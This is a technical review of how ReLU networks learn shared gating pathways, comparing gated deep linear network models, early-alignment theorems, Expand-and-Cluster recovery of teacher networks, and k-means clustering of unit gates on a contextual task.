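1. Removing an input feature or an output label from a pathway can't increase its largest singular value. This follows from a general theorem about submatrices, so pathways that use every feature and label are at least as fast.
2. The common pathway is faster than any pathway that is on for fewer inputs. The inputs contain no negative numbers and the common pathway's outputs are all positive, so each extra example strengthens the correlation.
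3. Pathways for single inputs lose. Once the common pathway has finished, the context features no longer correlate with the remaining error, so each such pathway has to learn from its item feature alone.
4. The remaining candidates are contextual pathways that are on in one context or in two. Jarvis and colleagues simulated both arrangements and found that the pathways on in two contexts learned faster and matched the ReLU network.

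The third and fourth steps take their list of candidates from the lemma, so they leave out patterns like 1110. The fourth step is also a simulation on only one dataset. The proof compares pathways by their largest singular values, while the proposition concerns the loss at every moment of training. Overall, the argument gives good evidence that the chosen gates beat the alternatives Jarvis and colleagues considered, but it does not prove that they beat every set of gates a ReLU network could form.

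The singular values of the remaining error could not have determined the outcome of the last step. Once the common pathway has fitted everything a linear map can fit, the remaining errors for each item sum to zero over the three contexts, so the sum of the errors in contexts 1 and 2 is the negative of the error in context 3. A pathway that is on in contexts 1 and 2 therefore has the same singular values as one that is on only in context 3, and neither has an advantage at this point.

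An earlier lead probably determines which pathways become active. While the common pathway is still learning, pathways that are on in two contexts see more examples that push their weights in the same direction, so they should enter the later stage with larger weights. Consistent with this, when Jarvis and colleagues trained all six contextual pathways together, those on in only one context stayed inactive.

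The four-context case also suggests that the early stage matters. If every context has the same structure, the remaining errors favour pathways that are on in two of the four contexts, because their singular values are about 1.15 times as large as those of pathways on in three. But the ReLN that Jarvis and colleagues matched to the ReLU network has pathways that are on in three contexts.

The remaining errors are also uncorrelated with the context features, so at first they can't build up the context weights that a unit needs for a contextual gate. Those weights have to come from earlier in training or from the random initialization.

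### Early alignment

While all the weights are tiny, the network's outputs are close to zero and its error on each example is close to the target itself. Each unit then learns almost independently of the others. Consider a network with a single output, and a unit with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $v$. In the form given by Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024), in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, its direction changes according to

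$$\frac{d}{dt}\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert} \approx \text{sign}(v)\,P_w\,x_a(w), \qquad x_a(w) = \sum_{i:\, w\cdot x_i > 0} y_i\,x_i .$$

The sum $x_a(w)$ covers only the examples for which the unit is on. For squared error, it equals $N$ times the $\Sigma^{yx}$ of a pathway with the same gates. The factor $P_w$ keeps only the part of this sum perpendicular to $w$, so the equation describes how $w$ turns, not how it grows. A unit with a positive outgoing weight turns towards $x_a(w)$, and a unit with a negative one turns away. As a unit turns, it may switch on or off for some examples, which changes the sum and gives the unit a new target direction. The unit can settle only where its target direction is consistent with its current gates.

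*Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly, 2018) shows that a given dataset has only finitely many such resting directions, however wide the network is. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and one output, in the limit of infinitely small initial weights and learning rate. In this limit, the units reach their directions before the loss changes noticeably. They then grow exponentially, at rates proportional to the length of $x_a$, so those with the longest $x_a$ start to affect the output first. For all but exceptional starting weights, the trained network computes one of finitely many functions.

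Units that share a direction share a gating pattern, so clustering depends on a result of this kind. The result also explains the XOR race. Checking every gate that a unit can form on that dataset yields six resting directions when $\Delta$ is between 0 and $\sqrt 2$. Units along two of these directions are active for a whole class, and units along each of the other four are active for a single example. The lengths of $x_a$ are $2\Delta$ and $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}$, which are four times the singular values in the table, so they also cross at $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3}$. The gates in the first two rows of the table drop out of the race because they have no resting direction. Above $\sqrt 2$, only the two class directions remain.

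A proof about infinitely small initial weights may not carry over to the finite ones used in practice. Min and colleagues note that the approximation above holds only while the weights stay small, which they do for a time of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Alignment has to finish within that time, but Maennel and colleagues give no bound on how long it takes. According to Min and colleagues, earlier proofs for finite initial weights required all the inputs to be orthogonal to one another or the dataset to amount to two points.

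Min and colleagues study data with labels +1 and −1 in which any two inputs have a positive inner product if their labels match and a negative one if they differ. Let $\mu$ be the smallest absolute cosine between any two inputs, and let $n$ be the number of examples. They prove that if the initial weights are small enough, every unit reaches one of three states within a time of order $\log n/\sqrt\mu$: on for exactly the positive examples, on for exactly the negative examples, or off for all of them. Each unit then stays in that state for the rest of training.

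For such data, a table of snapshots taken after alignment would contain at most three distinct rows, regardless of the network's width. The gates also stay constant, as Algorithm 1 requires. The XOR data satisfy the separation condition only when $\Delta$ is above $\sqrt2$, which is well beyond the crossover, where the class directions already have no competitors.

The theorem requires extremely small initial weights, with a scale at most of order $h^{-1/2}\exp(-n\log n/\sqrt\mu)$, where $h$ is the number of hidden units. Even for 24 perfectly separated examples, the exponential factor is about $10^{-33}$. The bound omits constants, so this figure is rough, but it is far below the $10^{-7}$ that Jarvis and colleagues used. The condition is sufficient but may be much stricter than necessary, so larger weights may also align, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

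Neither theorem covers the contextual task, because its network has many outputs. But an example from Maennel and colleagues suggests why a common pathway should appear early. They add a constant input of 1 to inputs that lie inside a ball of radius 1, and make every target positive. The only resting direction is then on for all the inputs. The inputs of the contextual task also have no negative inner products.

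The same example shows that idealised initial weights can be too small. In the limit where they approach zero, the network would compute a function that a single unit could compute, which is usually too simple to fit the data. With small but finite initial weights, some units still have weights that point in other directions when the loss begins to fall, and these units can grow later, when the errors have changed. This would be consistent with a common pathway forming first and contextual pathways forming later.

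*When Both Layers Learn* (Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi, 2026) drops the restriction to labels of +1 and −1, but its proof treats a network of only two ReLU units, trained to reproduce a linear function $a\cdot x$ of random Gaussian inputs. The two outgoing weights must start with opposite signs. From a moderately small random start, one unit turns towards $a$ and the other towards $-a$, then both grow and converge exactly. Their gating patterns end up opposite, so together the units cover all the inputs.

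The four-unit simulations by Tinaz and colleagues are less encouraging for clustering. No single unit lined up with $a$ or $-a$, but the sum of the units with positive outgoing weights and the sum of those with negative ones recovered the right directions. Units within each group pointed in different directions, so their gates differed on some inputs. These differences always show up with unlimited inputs. On a dataset of 24 inputs, they might affect one or two columns or none, and k-means could still group the units correctly.

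### Larger initial weights and more layers

Larger initial weights weaken every step of this argument. The weights stop being small sooner, so units have less time to turn, and fast pathways have less exponential growth in which to get ahead of slow ones. *The Neural Race Reduction* reports that routing networks reached zero training error from every initial scale tested, but only small scales produced a representation shared across the different kinds of input. From large scales, each kind of input kept its own random representation.

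Maennel and colleagues saw a similar change in what a network computes between its training points. They trained large networks, for example with 200 hidden units, on the points $x = -2, -1, 0, 1, 2$ with targets 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. When the initial weights were small, the network usually learned the zigzag that joins the points with straight lines. With larger initial weights it still fitted the points, but followed a more complicated curve between them. When they scaled the initial weights down in steps, the straight lines returned at about 0.1 times the original random weights.

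Tinaz and colleagues show that starting from larger values can also lead to a wrong answer. In one run, they started the two units near $1.5a$, and training stopped with the units at $a$ and $2a$, where the gradient was zero but the loss was not. Both units had the same gating pattern and were off for half of all inputs, so the network could not produce the outputs those inputs required.

The structure of the initial weights matters as well as their scale. Zhang and colleagues found that linear networks with large initial weights still learn in stages if those weights have only a few independent directions. Large independent random weights generally lack this structure. They also proved that if one ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights are the same positive multiple of another's, gradient flow keeps them proportional, so the two units share their gates for the rest of training. Units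 that start at random are never exactly proportional, so this result describes what alignment approximates but doesn't prove that it happens.

Much of the theory is still conjecture for deeper networks. Zhang and colleagues prove their result about proportional units for networks of any depth, but analyse how training approaches such states only for networks with one hidden layer whose units are linear or quadratic in their weights. They conjecture that the same distinctions predict how layers in deeper networks learn.

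The nesting rule also fails beyond the first hidden layer. A unit in the second layer receives the outputs of other units instead of the items and contexts, so it can have a gate like 0110. When Jarvis and colleagues added a second hidden layer, the network made little use of this freedom. Its first-layer units were on for every input, so that layer acted as a linear map, and the second layer again formed a common pathway and contextual pathways that were on in two of the three contexts. But over 100 runs, the weights lined up with the directions in the data at different times in different runs, and not always fully. This breaks an assumption behind the growth equation, so for two layers the theory describes a typical run instead of predicting each one.

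## Controlled tests where the right answer is known

The nesting rule still allows about 354,000 gating patterns on the contextual task. If training narrows these to four, a good clustering method should find exactly those four. Checking this requires a reference answer, which Jarvis and colleagues get from a GDLN that learns at the same pace as the ReLU network, and Martinelli and colleagues from a network whose weights they already have.

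### The contextual task

Each input names one of eight items and one of three contexts, which gives 24 inputs. The item and the context are each one-hot, meaning a list of zeros with a single one, so each input has 11 features. The network has to produce the item's properties. One block of output labels depends only on the item. *A Mathematical Theory of Context Controlled Semantic Development* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024), an earlier short paper on the same task, gives examples of these labels: all the items are alive, only the animals can move, and only the birds have feathers.

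Each of the other three blocks belongs to one context, and its labels must be zero in the other two contexts. The items in each block form a rough hierarchy, but the hierarchies differ, so two items can be similar in one context and dissimilar in another.

A linear network can learn the shared block but not the other three. Switching from one item to another changes a label by the same amount in every context, so the network can't make two items differ in context 1 and agree in contexts 2 and 3.

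Jarvis and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 700 hidden units on this task, using the settings given earlier and no penalty or bias towards context-specific units. They then looked for a GDLN with the same learning curve. They settled on one with a common pathway and three contextual pathways, each active in two of the three contexts. Each pathway has 100 units, which is more than enough because a linear pathway needs no more units than the number of independent directions it has to learn, and only ten of the 11 input features are independent.

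### How pathways shared between contexts give context-specific answers

No pathway is reserved for a single context, even though most of the labels are. Simple arithmetic explains this if we assume, as Jarvis and colleagues do in their derivation, that the common pathway finishes learning first.

For a given item and label, let $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ be the errors that remain in the three contexts. They add up to zero. Let $p_k$ be the output of the contextual pathway that is off in context $k$. In context 1 the other two contextual pathways are on, so they have to supply the missing amount, and likewise for the other contexts:

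$$p_2 + p_3 = r_1, \qquad p_1 + p_3 = r_2, \qquad p_1 + p_2 = r_3 .$$

The solution is $p_k = -r_k$. Each pathway learns the negative of the error in the one context where it is off.

Suppose four of the eight items have a certain label in context 1, and no item has it in contexts 2 or 3. For an item with the label, the pathways contribute the following amounts.

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
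|---|---|---|---|
| Common pathway | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Pathway off in context 1 | off | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Pathway off in context 2 | 1/6 | off | 1/6 |
| Pathway off in context 3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | off |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pathway that is off in context 3 correctly raises the label in context 1 but also wrongly raises it in context 2. The pathway that is off in context 1 cancels this error. Jarvis and colleagues describe the pathways as a balance of this kind, in which each makes errors that others learn to cancel. Removing the pathway that is off in context 1 would leave the answers in context 1 unchanged, but the label would wrongly appear at a strength of 1/3 in the other two contexts.

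These units have mixed selectivity because they respond in several contexts instead of one. The label "contextual pathway" therefore describes when the units are on, not what they compute. For example, the pathway that is off in context 1 suppresses context 1's labels in the other contexts, but this role can't be seen from its gates.

The GDLN simplifies the ReLU network by giving its contextual pathways only the item as input, since their gates come from outside. A ReLU unit needs weights from the context features to produce its gate, and whenever it is on, those weights add a constant to its response. The constant depends only on the context, so the common pathway can subtract it. This may be why the simplification worsens the match only slightly.

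### The match with the ReLU network

Jarvis and colleagues compared the loss curves, outputs and hidden layers of the ReLU network and the four-pathway GDLN. The two loss curves closely matched each other and the curve predicted from the learning equations. The outputs also agreed at the points sampled during training. To compare the hidden layers, they used multidimensional scaling, which places the 24 inputs on a plane so that the distances between points approximate the distances between the hidden-layer responses. The two maps were nearly the same throughout training.

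The third comparison is useful because it doesn't require matching individual units, which is impossible here since the networks differ in size. According to an appendix, the GDLN has as many hidden units as the ReLU network, but four pathways of 100 units make 400, not 700. The totals match only for the seven-pathway GDLN that Jarvis and colleagues also trained. The discrepancy shouldn't matter much, because extra units mainly give a pathway a slightly stronger start, and the waiting time depends on the logarithm of the starting strength.

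The 2024 paper tests the hidden layer behaviourally by adding a new label for the first item in each context and examining how the networks extend it to other items. Both networks extended the label within the context, more strongly to items that resembled the first. If only the new output weights change in such a test, how strongly the label spreads from one item to another depends on how much the hidden responses to the two items overlap. Two networks with the same loss but different hidden responses would therefore generally extend the label differently.

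A close match means little if many sets of gates would give one, so these comparisons need an alternative model. Jarvis and colleagues use one they call "GDLN Single", which also has a common pathway and three contextual ones, but each contextual pathway is on in only one context. This model can also represent the correct answers. In the example above, the three pathways would supply 1/3, −1/6 and −1/6 in their own contexts, and the totals would again be 1, 0 and 0. Its accuracy after training therefore could not rule it out. Jarvis and colleagues reject it because it learned more slowly than the ReLU network, while the GDLN with shared pathways learned about as fast as the ReLU network.

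This is good evidence against the most intuitive alternative, a separate module for each context, but weaker evidence that the four patterns are the only answer, because the uniqueness proof has gaps. The "right answer" for the clustering is also a conclusion drawn from matching learning curves, since nobody built these four pathways into the network.

### Recovering the four gates by clustering

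When Jarvis and colleagues applied Algorithm 1 to this task with $k = 4$, the centroids reproduced the gates of the GDLN. One centroid was on for all 24 inputs, and each of the other three was on for the 16 inputs of two contexts. With smaller values of $k$, the clustering found the common pathway but merged some of the others. The paper demonstrates Algorithm 1 only on this one small dataset.

The agreement is informative because two quite different procedures led to the same gates. K-means receives no information about contexts, targets or pathways, and Jarvis and colleagues established the match between the learning curves without relying on the clustering.

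However, the task is easy for k-means because the four patterns are far apart. A unit from the common pathway would have to be off for more than four of the eight inputs in a context before k-means assigned it to the wrong cluster.

Jarvis and colleagues present the centroids as a picture, but don't report cluster sizes, the share of rows that differ from their centroid, or how often repeating the whole procedure gave the same result. These numbers matter for one of their stronger claims, that the ReLU network contains no units specific to a single context. A row that is on only in context 1 differs from two of the contextual patterns on eight inputs and from the common pattern on sixteen, so it would join a contextual cluster. If one row in a hundred were like this, the affected entries of the centroid would fall from 1 to 0.99, too small a change to see in the picture.

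Counting the rows directly would resolve this question. For each unit in the final snapshot, one could record the contexts where it is on and weight the unit by the size of its contribution to the output. The count would take little compute and wouldn't depend on $k$.

### More contexts

Jarvis and colleagues then increased the number of contexts $C$ from three to four and five, giving every context the same hierarchy to isolate the effect of $C$. In each case they matched the ReLU network with a GDLN that has a common pathway and $C$ contextual pathways, each active in all contexts but one. They conclude that units become more widely shared as contexts are added. They built these gates by hand and did not show that clustering would recover them.

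The arithmetic from the three-context case carries over. With one pathway off in each context, the solution is still $p_k = -r_k$ for any $C$. The symmetry between contexts also gives a closed equation for the strength $a$ of an association in a contextual pathway:

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\left(s - \frac{a\,d}{C-1}\right).$$

This is the growth equation from the theory section with the input variance $d$ divided by $C-1$, so the strength levels off at $(C-1)s/d$ instead of $s/d$. A pathway that learned alone would settle on the average error over the contexts in which it is on, which is only $-r_k/(C-1)$. When the contextual pathways learn together, the others partly cancel its output, so it has to grow $C-1$ times as strong.

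The final equations in the paper's appendix agree with this apart from misprints. The derivation uses the overlap between the output directions of two contextual pathways, which the appendix gives as −1/6 for four contexts and −1/12 for five. Those values don't lead to the stated result, and the correct ones are −1/3 and −1/4. The printed solutions also lack a minus sign in the exponent.

The simulated strengths and losses followed the predictions closely for all three values of $C$. This confirms the equation, but it is weaker evidence about the gates than it seems. A pathway that is on in only one context has the same $s$ as one that is off only in that context, and its input variance is $d/(C-1)$ because it is on for fewer inputs. The two pathways therefore have the same growth equation. If the rival's contextual pathways started from the same strength, they would follow the same curve,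 so this part of the prediction can't be used to distinguish the two.

A simulation in which all the pathways learn together from the start can tell them apart, and Jarvis and colleagues ran one for three contexts. They list no rival GDLNs trained for four or five. With four contexts, there are 14 ways for a pathway to be on in some contexts but not all: four with one context, six with two and four with three. The pathways on in two contexts are the most important omission because, as the theory section noted, the remaining errors favour them slightly. The match for four and five contexts therefore shows that the proposed gates are adequate, but not that they are better than the alternatives.

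Clustering would be a natural way to fill this gap, since no one would have to think of the candidate gates in advance. A table from a four-context network should contain rows with 24 ones out of 32 if the proposed gates are right, and rows with 16 ones if the pathways are on in two contexts.

### A second hidden layer

With a second hidden layer, the contextual pathways are again on in two of the three contexts, but this result is harder to establish because the timing of learning varies between runs. Jarvis and colleagues trained the ReLU network and the corresponding GDLN 100 times each.

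To compare the two sets of runs, they picked from each set the loss curve closest to the average. These two curves agreed well, and the remaining curves had a similar spread in both sets. When the loss reached a plateau, the sampled outputs of the two networks also agreed. The contextual pathways appeared only around epoch 12,000, so these runs must have been longer than the 8,000 epochs the appendix lists for all contextual tasks.

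Requiring a match only between typical runs is looser than requiring one between every pair of runs, so more sets of gates could qualify. The argument for uniqueness also doesn't apply beyond the first hidden layer. These are both reasons to be less confident in the gates of the two-layer network.

Jarvis and colleagues did not report clustering for this network either. Algorithm 1 could handle the variation in timing, since k-means doesn't use the epoch of a row. It would need a separate table for each layer. A first layer that is always on would produce a table with one distinct row, so $k = 4$ would make no sense there. In the second layer, early patterns could dominate the table because the contextual pathways take a long time to appear.

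### Recovering the units of a known network

The weakness of the contextual task as a test is that its answer is inferred. Expand-and-Cluster avoids this because the experimenters can check the result against the teacher's own weights. Martinelli and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. Feed inputs to the teacher and record its outputs. Train a few students of increasing width for a short time to find a width at which the error gets close to zero.
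2. Train $N$ students of that width, from different random weights, until their error is as low as possible.
3. Pool the students' hidden units and cluster them by their incoming weights. Discard small or poorly aligned clusters, and replace each remaining cluster with a single unit.
4. Adjust the weights of the resulting network by further training.

The third step uses hierarchical clustering. Each unit starts as its own cluster, and the procedure repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members. This gives a tree of merges, which the user can cut at any height to get a set of clusters. Martinelli and colleagues cut it at the height that gives the most clusters of at least $\gamma N$ units, for some fraction $\gamma$. They then remove clusters in which the median angle between weight vectors is above a limit $\beta$. For ReLU units they measure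 distance by angle from the start, because scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor doesn't change the network's output.

The size rule applies to the number of units in a cluster, not the number of students. With 20 students and $\gamma = 0.5$, a cluster needs ten units, which could in principle come from fewer than ten students if some contain several copies.

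The students have to be wider than the teacher because students of the same width tend to get stuck. For one teacher with 16 inputs and four hidden units, only 2 of 1,024 students of the same width reached a solution. With the same total computation, Martinelli and colleagues trained 128 students eight times as wide, and 72 succeeded. The extra units help the students find the solution, and the clustering then removes them.

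The 150 artificial teachers were designed to be difficult. They had 2 to 32 inputs and 2 to 8 hidden units, and their outputs formed patterns like a chequerboard or a generalised XOR. With students four times as wide as their teachers, the method recovered 118 teachers, 111 of them with exactly the right number of hidden units and the other seven with at most four too many. Teachers with more hidden units relative to inputs were harder to recover. The students of the hardest teachers were still improving when training ended, so at least some of the failures came from too little training rather than a fault in the clustering.

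Martinelli and colleagues also tried teachers trained on images. The next table shows the size of the reconstructed layer. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between a teacher unit's weights and those of its reconstruction, so zero means the two weight vectors point in the same direction.

| Teacher's training data | Type of unit | Units in teacher | Units in reconstruction | Average cosine distance |
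|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Smooth, asymmetric | 256 | about 258 | 0.0002 |
| Handwritten digits | ReLU | 64 | about 72 | 0.0005 |
| Small colour photographs | Smooth, asymmetric | 64 | 64 | 0.005 |
| Small colour photographs | ReLU | 64 | about 123 | 0.0024 |

In the last row, the average distance is small, so the method did find close matches for the teacher's units. It also kept about 59 others, which makes the result look like a failure when judged by size alone. In this test, the main risk with ReLU units was reporting too many rather than missing real ones.

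The method also worked when the teacher was trained on digits and the students learned its responses to pictures of clothing, though the reconstruction was about 11% too large. In tests on small teachers trained on digits, five students were enough to keep the excess below 10%. For a teacher with three hidden layers of 30 units, 50 students recovered the layer sizes except for four extra units in the last layer.

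Units in the students' higher layers line up with the teacher's only when the error is extremely low. Martinelli and colleagues therefore reconstruct the first layer, fix it, train new students on its outputs and repeat this one layer at a time. They first tried clustering all the layers of the same students, but found this too brittle.

### Clustering weights and clustering gates

Both methods pool units from several runs and look for what recurs, but they group units by different properties.

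| | Algorithm 1 | Expand-and-Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Each row is | a unit's gates on all inputs | a unit's incoming weights |
| Taken | every 100 epochs | at the end of training |
| Number of clusters | fixed by the user | follows from the cut, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ |
| Surplus units | remain in some cluster | dropped if their cluster is small or misaligned |
| A cluster stands for | a pathway with many units | one unit of the teacher |
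| Reference answer | GDLN with a matching learning curve | the teacher's own weights |

The success of Expand-and-Cluster therefore does not carry over directly to gates. Clustering by weights would not have found the pathways of the contextual task. A contextual pathway may have to learn up to seven independent directions (one fewer than the number of items), and the weights of its units must then point in at least that many directions. The units would end up in many small clusters even though their gates are the same.

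Clustering by gates has the opposite limitation. It can't separate two teacher units that are on for the same inputs, no matter how different their weights are. This is acceptable for finding pathways but makes the method unsuitable for recovering weights.

Gates have an advantage with inputs that hardly vary. Corner pixels have nearly the same value in every digit image, so the weights attached to them stay close to their random starting values. Martinelli and colleagues had to exclude these weights because they made matching units look different. A pixel that is zero in every image adds nothing to a unit's input sum, so its weight can't affect the gates.

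The rule for dropping surplus units would also be useful with Algorithm 1. A user who records which run each row came from could keep only the patterns that appear in, say, at least half of the runs. This would remove patterns that arise by chance from one random start, but not patterns that appear in every run without being used by the network.

A teacher could also provide the missing test of Algorithm 1: build a ReLU teacher whose units fall into a known number of gating patterns, train students on its outputs, and check whether k-means finds those patterns. Symmetry between units with opposite weights would complicate the scoring, because a student could match the teacher's outputs exactly and still have different gates. Expand-and-Cluster handles this by treating opposite weight directions as equivalent and correcting the difference with a linear term.

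Planting groups of inputs is another option. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) describes an experiment in which the data have known clusters and a ReLU network with 4,096 hidden units learns from them. The experimenters then recover groups from the trained network by clustering the inputs, the columns of the table instead of its rows. Each input is described by the share of the total response that comes from each important unit $j$:

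$$p_j(x) = \frac{|a_j|\,\max(0,\; w_j\cdot x + b_j)}{\sum_{\ell}|a_\ell|\,\max(0,\; w_\ell\cdot x + b_\ell)} .$$

Here $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the unit's incoming weights and bias, $a_j$ is its outgoing weight, and the sum runs over the important units. This measure, unlike a row of gates, reflects the size of the response and of the outgoing weight, so units with little effect on the output also have little effect on the grouping.

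The comparisons are the part of this design that is useful for Algorithm 1. The experimenters train a separate simple predictor for each recovered group and compare the results with those from predictors for the true groups and from a single predictor for all the data. Every method uses the same training and test examples. Because the predictors for the true groups set a benchmark, the experiment can separate errors in the grouping from limitations of the predictors. An equivalent test of Algorithm 1 would train one GDLN with the clustered gates and another with gates known to be correct.

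### Networks whose modules nobody knows

In the contextual task, Jarvis and colleagues knew which property of the inputs to look at, so they arranged the 24 columns by context, and a centroid that was on in two contexts appeared as two solid blocks. With ten thousand unordered photographs, an equally clean centroid would look like noise. Clustering would list the photographs for which a group of units is on, but someone would still have to work out what those photographs have in common. Known-answer tests skip this step because the experimenter supplies the categories.

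Recovering units also doesn't explain what they do. Expand-and-Cluster reconstructed the hidden layer of a network trained on digits almost exactly, but nobody knew beforehand what those units did, and the reconstruction did not reveal it. The reference answer in that test is a set of weights, which does not identify any modules.

These tests also never apply Algorithm 1 to a network that learned its task without forming a few shared patterns, so they don't measure how often the method would report convincing modules where there are none. A wide network in the lazy regime would be a suitable control. Its gates are mostly random, so its centroids should be blurred. If they looked clean, clean centroids would be poor evidence of modules in other networks.

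Part of the contextual test also works on networks where the right answer is unknown. A user can build a GDLN from the clustered gates and compare its learning curve and outputs with those of the ReLU network. A poor match would show that the gates are wrong or incomplete. A GDLN that copies the ReLU network unit by unit always matches perfectly, so a good match would support the gates only to the extent that the GDLN has few pathways and plausible alternatives fail to match. Choosing those alternatives would be much harder for a network trained on photographs than it was with three contexts.

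## The number of clusters and the effect of averaging

On the contextual task, Algorithm 1 recovered the GDLN's gates only at $k = 4$. Jarvis and colleagues also show the centroids for $k = 2$ and $k = 3$. For all three values of $k$, one centroid resembles the common pathway, which they attribute to the pathway's early appearance in training. With two clusters, the other centroid is off in context 1 and on in contexts 2 and 3. With three, the centroid that resembles the common pathway has lower entries for the eight inputs of context 2 than for the other inputs. According to Jarvis and colleagues, its cluster also contains the units that are on only in contexts 1 and 3. They take the lower entries as a sign that $k$ is too small.

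### Why the common pattern absorbs the others

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, reproduces these results. The label 111 stands for the pattern that is on in all three contexts, and 110, 101 and 011 stand for the patterns that are on in two. The calculation assumes that the table contains only these four patterns, with $n$ rows of each. Each pattern that is on in two contexts differs from 111 on eight inputs and from each of the other two on sixteen.

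Suppose k-means merges a group of $a$ identical rows with a group of $b$ identical rows. On an input where the two groups disagree, the merged centroid is a fraction, and the squared distances add up to

$$a\left(\frac{b}{a+b}\right)^2 + b\left(\frac{a}{a+b}\right)^2 = \frac{ab}{a+b}.$$

The merger raises the clustering objective by this amount times the number of inputs on which the groups disagree. With $n$ rows in each group, merging the common pattern with a contextual one adds $4n$, and merging two contextual patterns adds $8n$. So with only three clusters, the objective is lowest when the common pattern is merged with a contextual one. The table gives the best division for each $k$ and its average silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are.

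| $k$ | Patterns that share a cluster | Centroids, by context | Total cost $J$ | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four | (¾, ¾, ¾) | $18n$ | not defined |
| 2 | 111, 110 and 101 | (1, ⅔, ⅔), (0, 1, 1) | $10.67n$ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 111 and 101 | (1, ½, 1), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) | $4n$ | 0.81 |
| 4 | none | the four patterns | 0 | 1.00 |

The divisions that Jarvis and colleagues found for $k = 2$ and $k = 3$ are each one of three with equal clustering error. The common pathway lies closer to each of the other patterns than they lie to one another, so a centroid near it is always a compromise that adds little error. This is enough to explain why the pathway appears at every $k$, even without its early start.

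At $k = 3$, the best merger still combines the common group with a contextual group when the groups differ in size. Suppose the common group has $c$ rows and the two smallest contextual groups have $a$ and $b$ rows, with $a \le b$. Merging the common group with the smallest contextual group adds $8ca/(c+a)$ to the squared error, which is less than $8a$. Merging the two contextual groups adds $16ab/(a+b)$, which is at least $8a$. The smallest contextual group is therefore always the first to merge with the common one.

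Rounding the centroid to get usable gates erases the minority pattern completely. The entry for the disputed context is $c/(c+a)$. If the common rows outnumber the contextual ones, this rounds to 1, the centroid becomes 111, and the contextual pattern is lost. If the contextual rows are in the majority, the entry rounds to 0 and the common pattern is lost. At $k = 2$ with equal groups, rounding (1, ⅔, ⅔) gives 111 and loses two contextual patterns. Before rounding, the fraction is the only trace of the minority pattern, and it can be easy to miss. With 17 common rows for every contextual row, the entry is 0.94.

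The costs in the table also give little warning that $k = 3$ is too small. The second cluster saves $7.33n$, the third $6.67n$ and the fourth only $4n$, so the last real pattern brings the smallest saving. With more contexts, the problem gets worse. If each contextual pattern is off in exactly one context, then merging the common pattern with $m$ contextual ones costs

$$8n\,\frac{m^2}{m+1}.$$

With five contexts and six patterns, successive clusters save $7.7n$, $7.6n$, $7.3n$, $6.7n$ and $4n$. The curve is almost straight until the last step, so someone looking for diminishing returns could easily stop at five clusters. Only the flat stretch after the sixth cluster would show that five was too few.

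A dulled block can also appear when $k$ is right, because k-means may get stuck. Suppose $k = 4$ and the starting centers are two rows of 110, one of 111 and one of 101. The 011 rows join the 111 rows and stay there, while two centers split the 110 group. If the groups are equal in size, four randomly chosen rows come from four different groups only about 9% of the time. Some other starts also lead to the right answer, but it makes sense to try several dozen starts before raising $k$.

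### What a fractional entry can mean

Jarvis and colleagues say that fractional entries in a centroid may arise because there are too few clusters or because a group's gates don't stay consistent during training. Noise from early snapshots could also cause them. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the centroid alone doesn't show which applies.

The rows behind the centroid contain the missing information, provided the user has kept the list of units, runs and epochs suggested earlier.

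| Cause | Gates in the dulled block | Dates | Runs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of unit in one cluster | All on in some rows, all off in others | Both types in the same snapshots, late ones included | Similar split in each run | More clusters or more restarts |
| Units that switch during training | All on in some rows, all off in others | The same unit has one pattern early and the other late | Same order, perhaps at different epochs | A gate that changes over time |
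| Noise from early snapshots | Many partial patterns | Mostly the first snapshots | Different inputs in each run | Leave out the first snapshots |

The easiest way to check an ambiguous entry in a cluster's mean is to compute the mean separately for each snapshot and plot that entry over time. If the cluster contains two stable types of unit, the line stays near 0.5. If all the units switch at about the same time, the line jumps from one end of the scale to the other. A gradual slope could mean that units switch at different times or that the mix of types changes, and telling these apart requires following individual units.

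Raising $k$ is the wrong response to switching. In the six-row example, unit A went from 1110 to 1111. A fourth cluster would give each version of A its own centroid, which would remove the 0.5 entry. But a GDLN with those gates would have both pathways available throughout training, while the ReLU network had a single unit whose gates changed. Some units in language models also drift during training, so this problem isn't limited to small examples.

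The contextual task is simple enough that we can calculate what early noise looks like in an untrained unit. As in the nesting rule, each context sets a threshold that an item's weight must exceed to switch the unit on. With random weights, the thresholds and item weights come from the same distribution, so the number of items that switch the unit on in a given context is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. In a block of trained context gates, that number should nearly always be 0 or 8.

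An untrained unit can have a perfect context gate by chance. The three context thresholds create four intervals, and all eight item weights must fall in the same one. This happens in 4 of the 165 possible arrangements, or 2.4% of the time. A layer of 700 untrained units should therefore have about 17 context gates, including roughly four units that are always on and four that are on in exactly two contexts. Only a much larger number in a trained network, such as hundreds, would suggest that training produced them.

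This kind of noise is unlikely to explain a clearly dulled block. In a run of 8,000 epochs, the first snapshot supplies one row in 80, and random rows are on for half the inputs on average. If these rows are spread evenly over the clusters, they lower an entry of 1 by less than 0.01. The gates would have to stay random for about 1,600 epochs to lower it to 0.9. Noise should also dull every block that is on, but the published centroid for $k = 3$ was dulled mainly in the middle.

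### Choosing $k$ by comparing networks

To choose $k$, Jarvis and colleagues train a GDLN with the gates found for each value and measure the mean squared error between its outputs and those of the ReLU network. They plot this error against $k$ and choose the value at the elbow, $k = 4$, after which more clusters bring little improvement.

This is a better test than the k-means objective because it measures what the gates do in a network. Its result should also level off when extra clusters add no new gating patterns. If a fifth centroid rounds to an existing pattern, the GDLN gains a second pathway with the same gates, and the two together behave like one wider pathway that learns almost the same way as the original.

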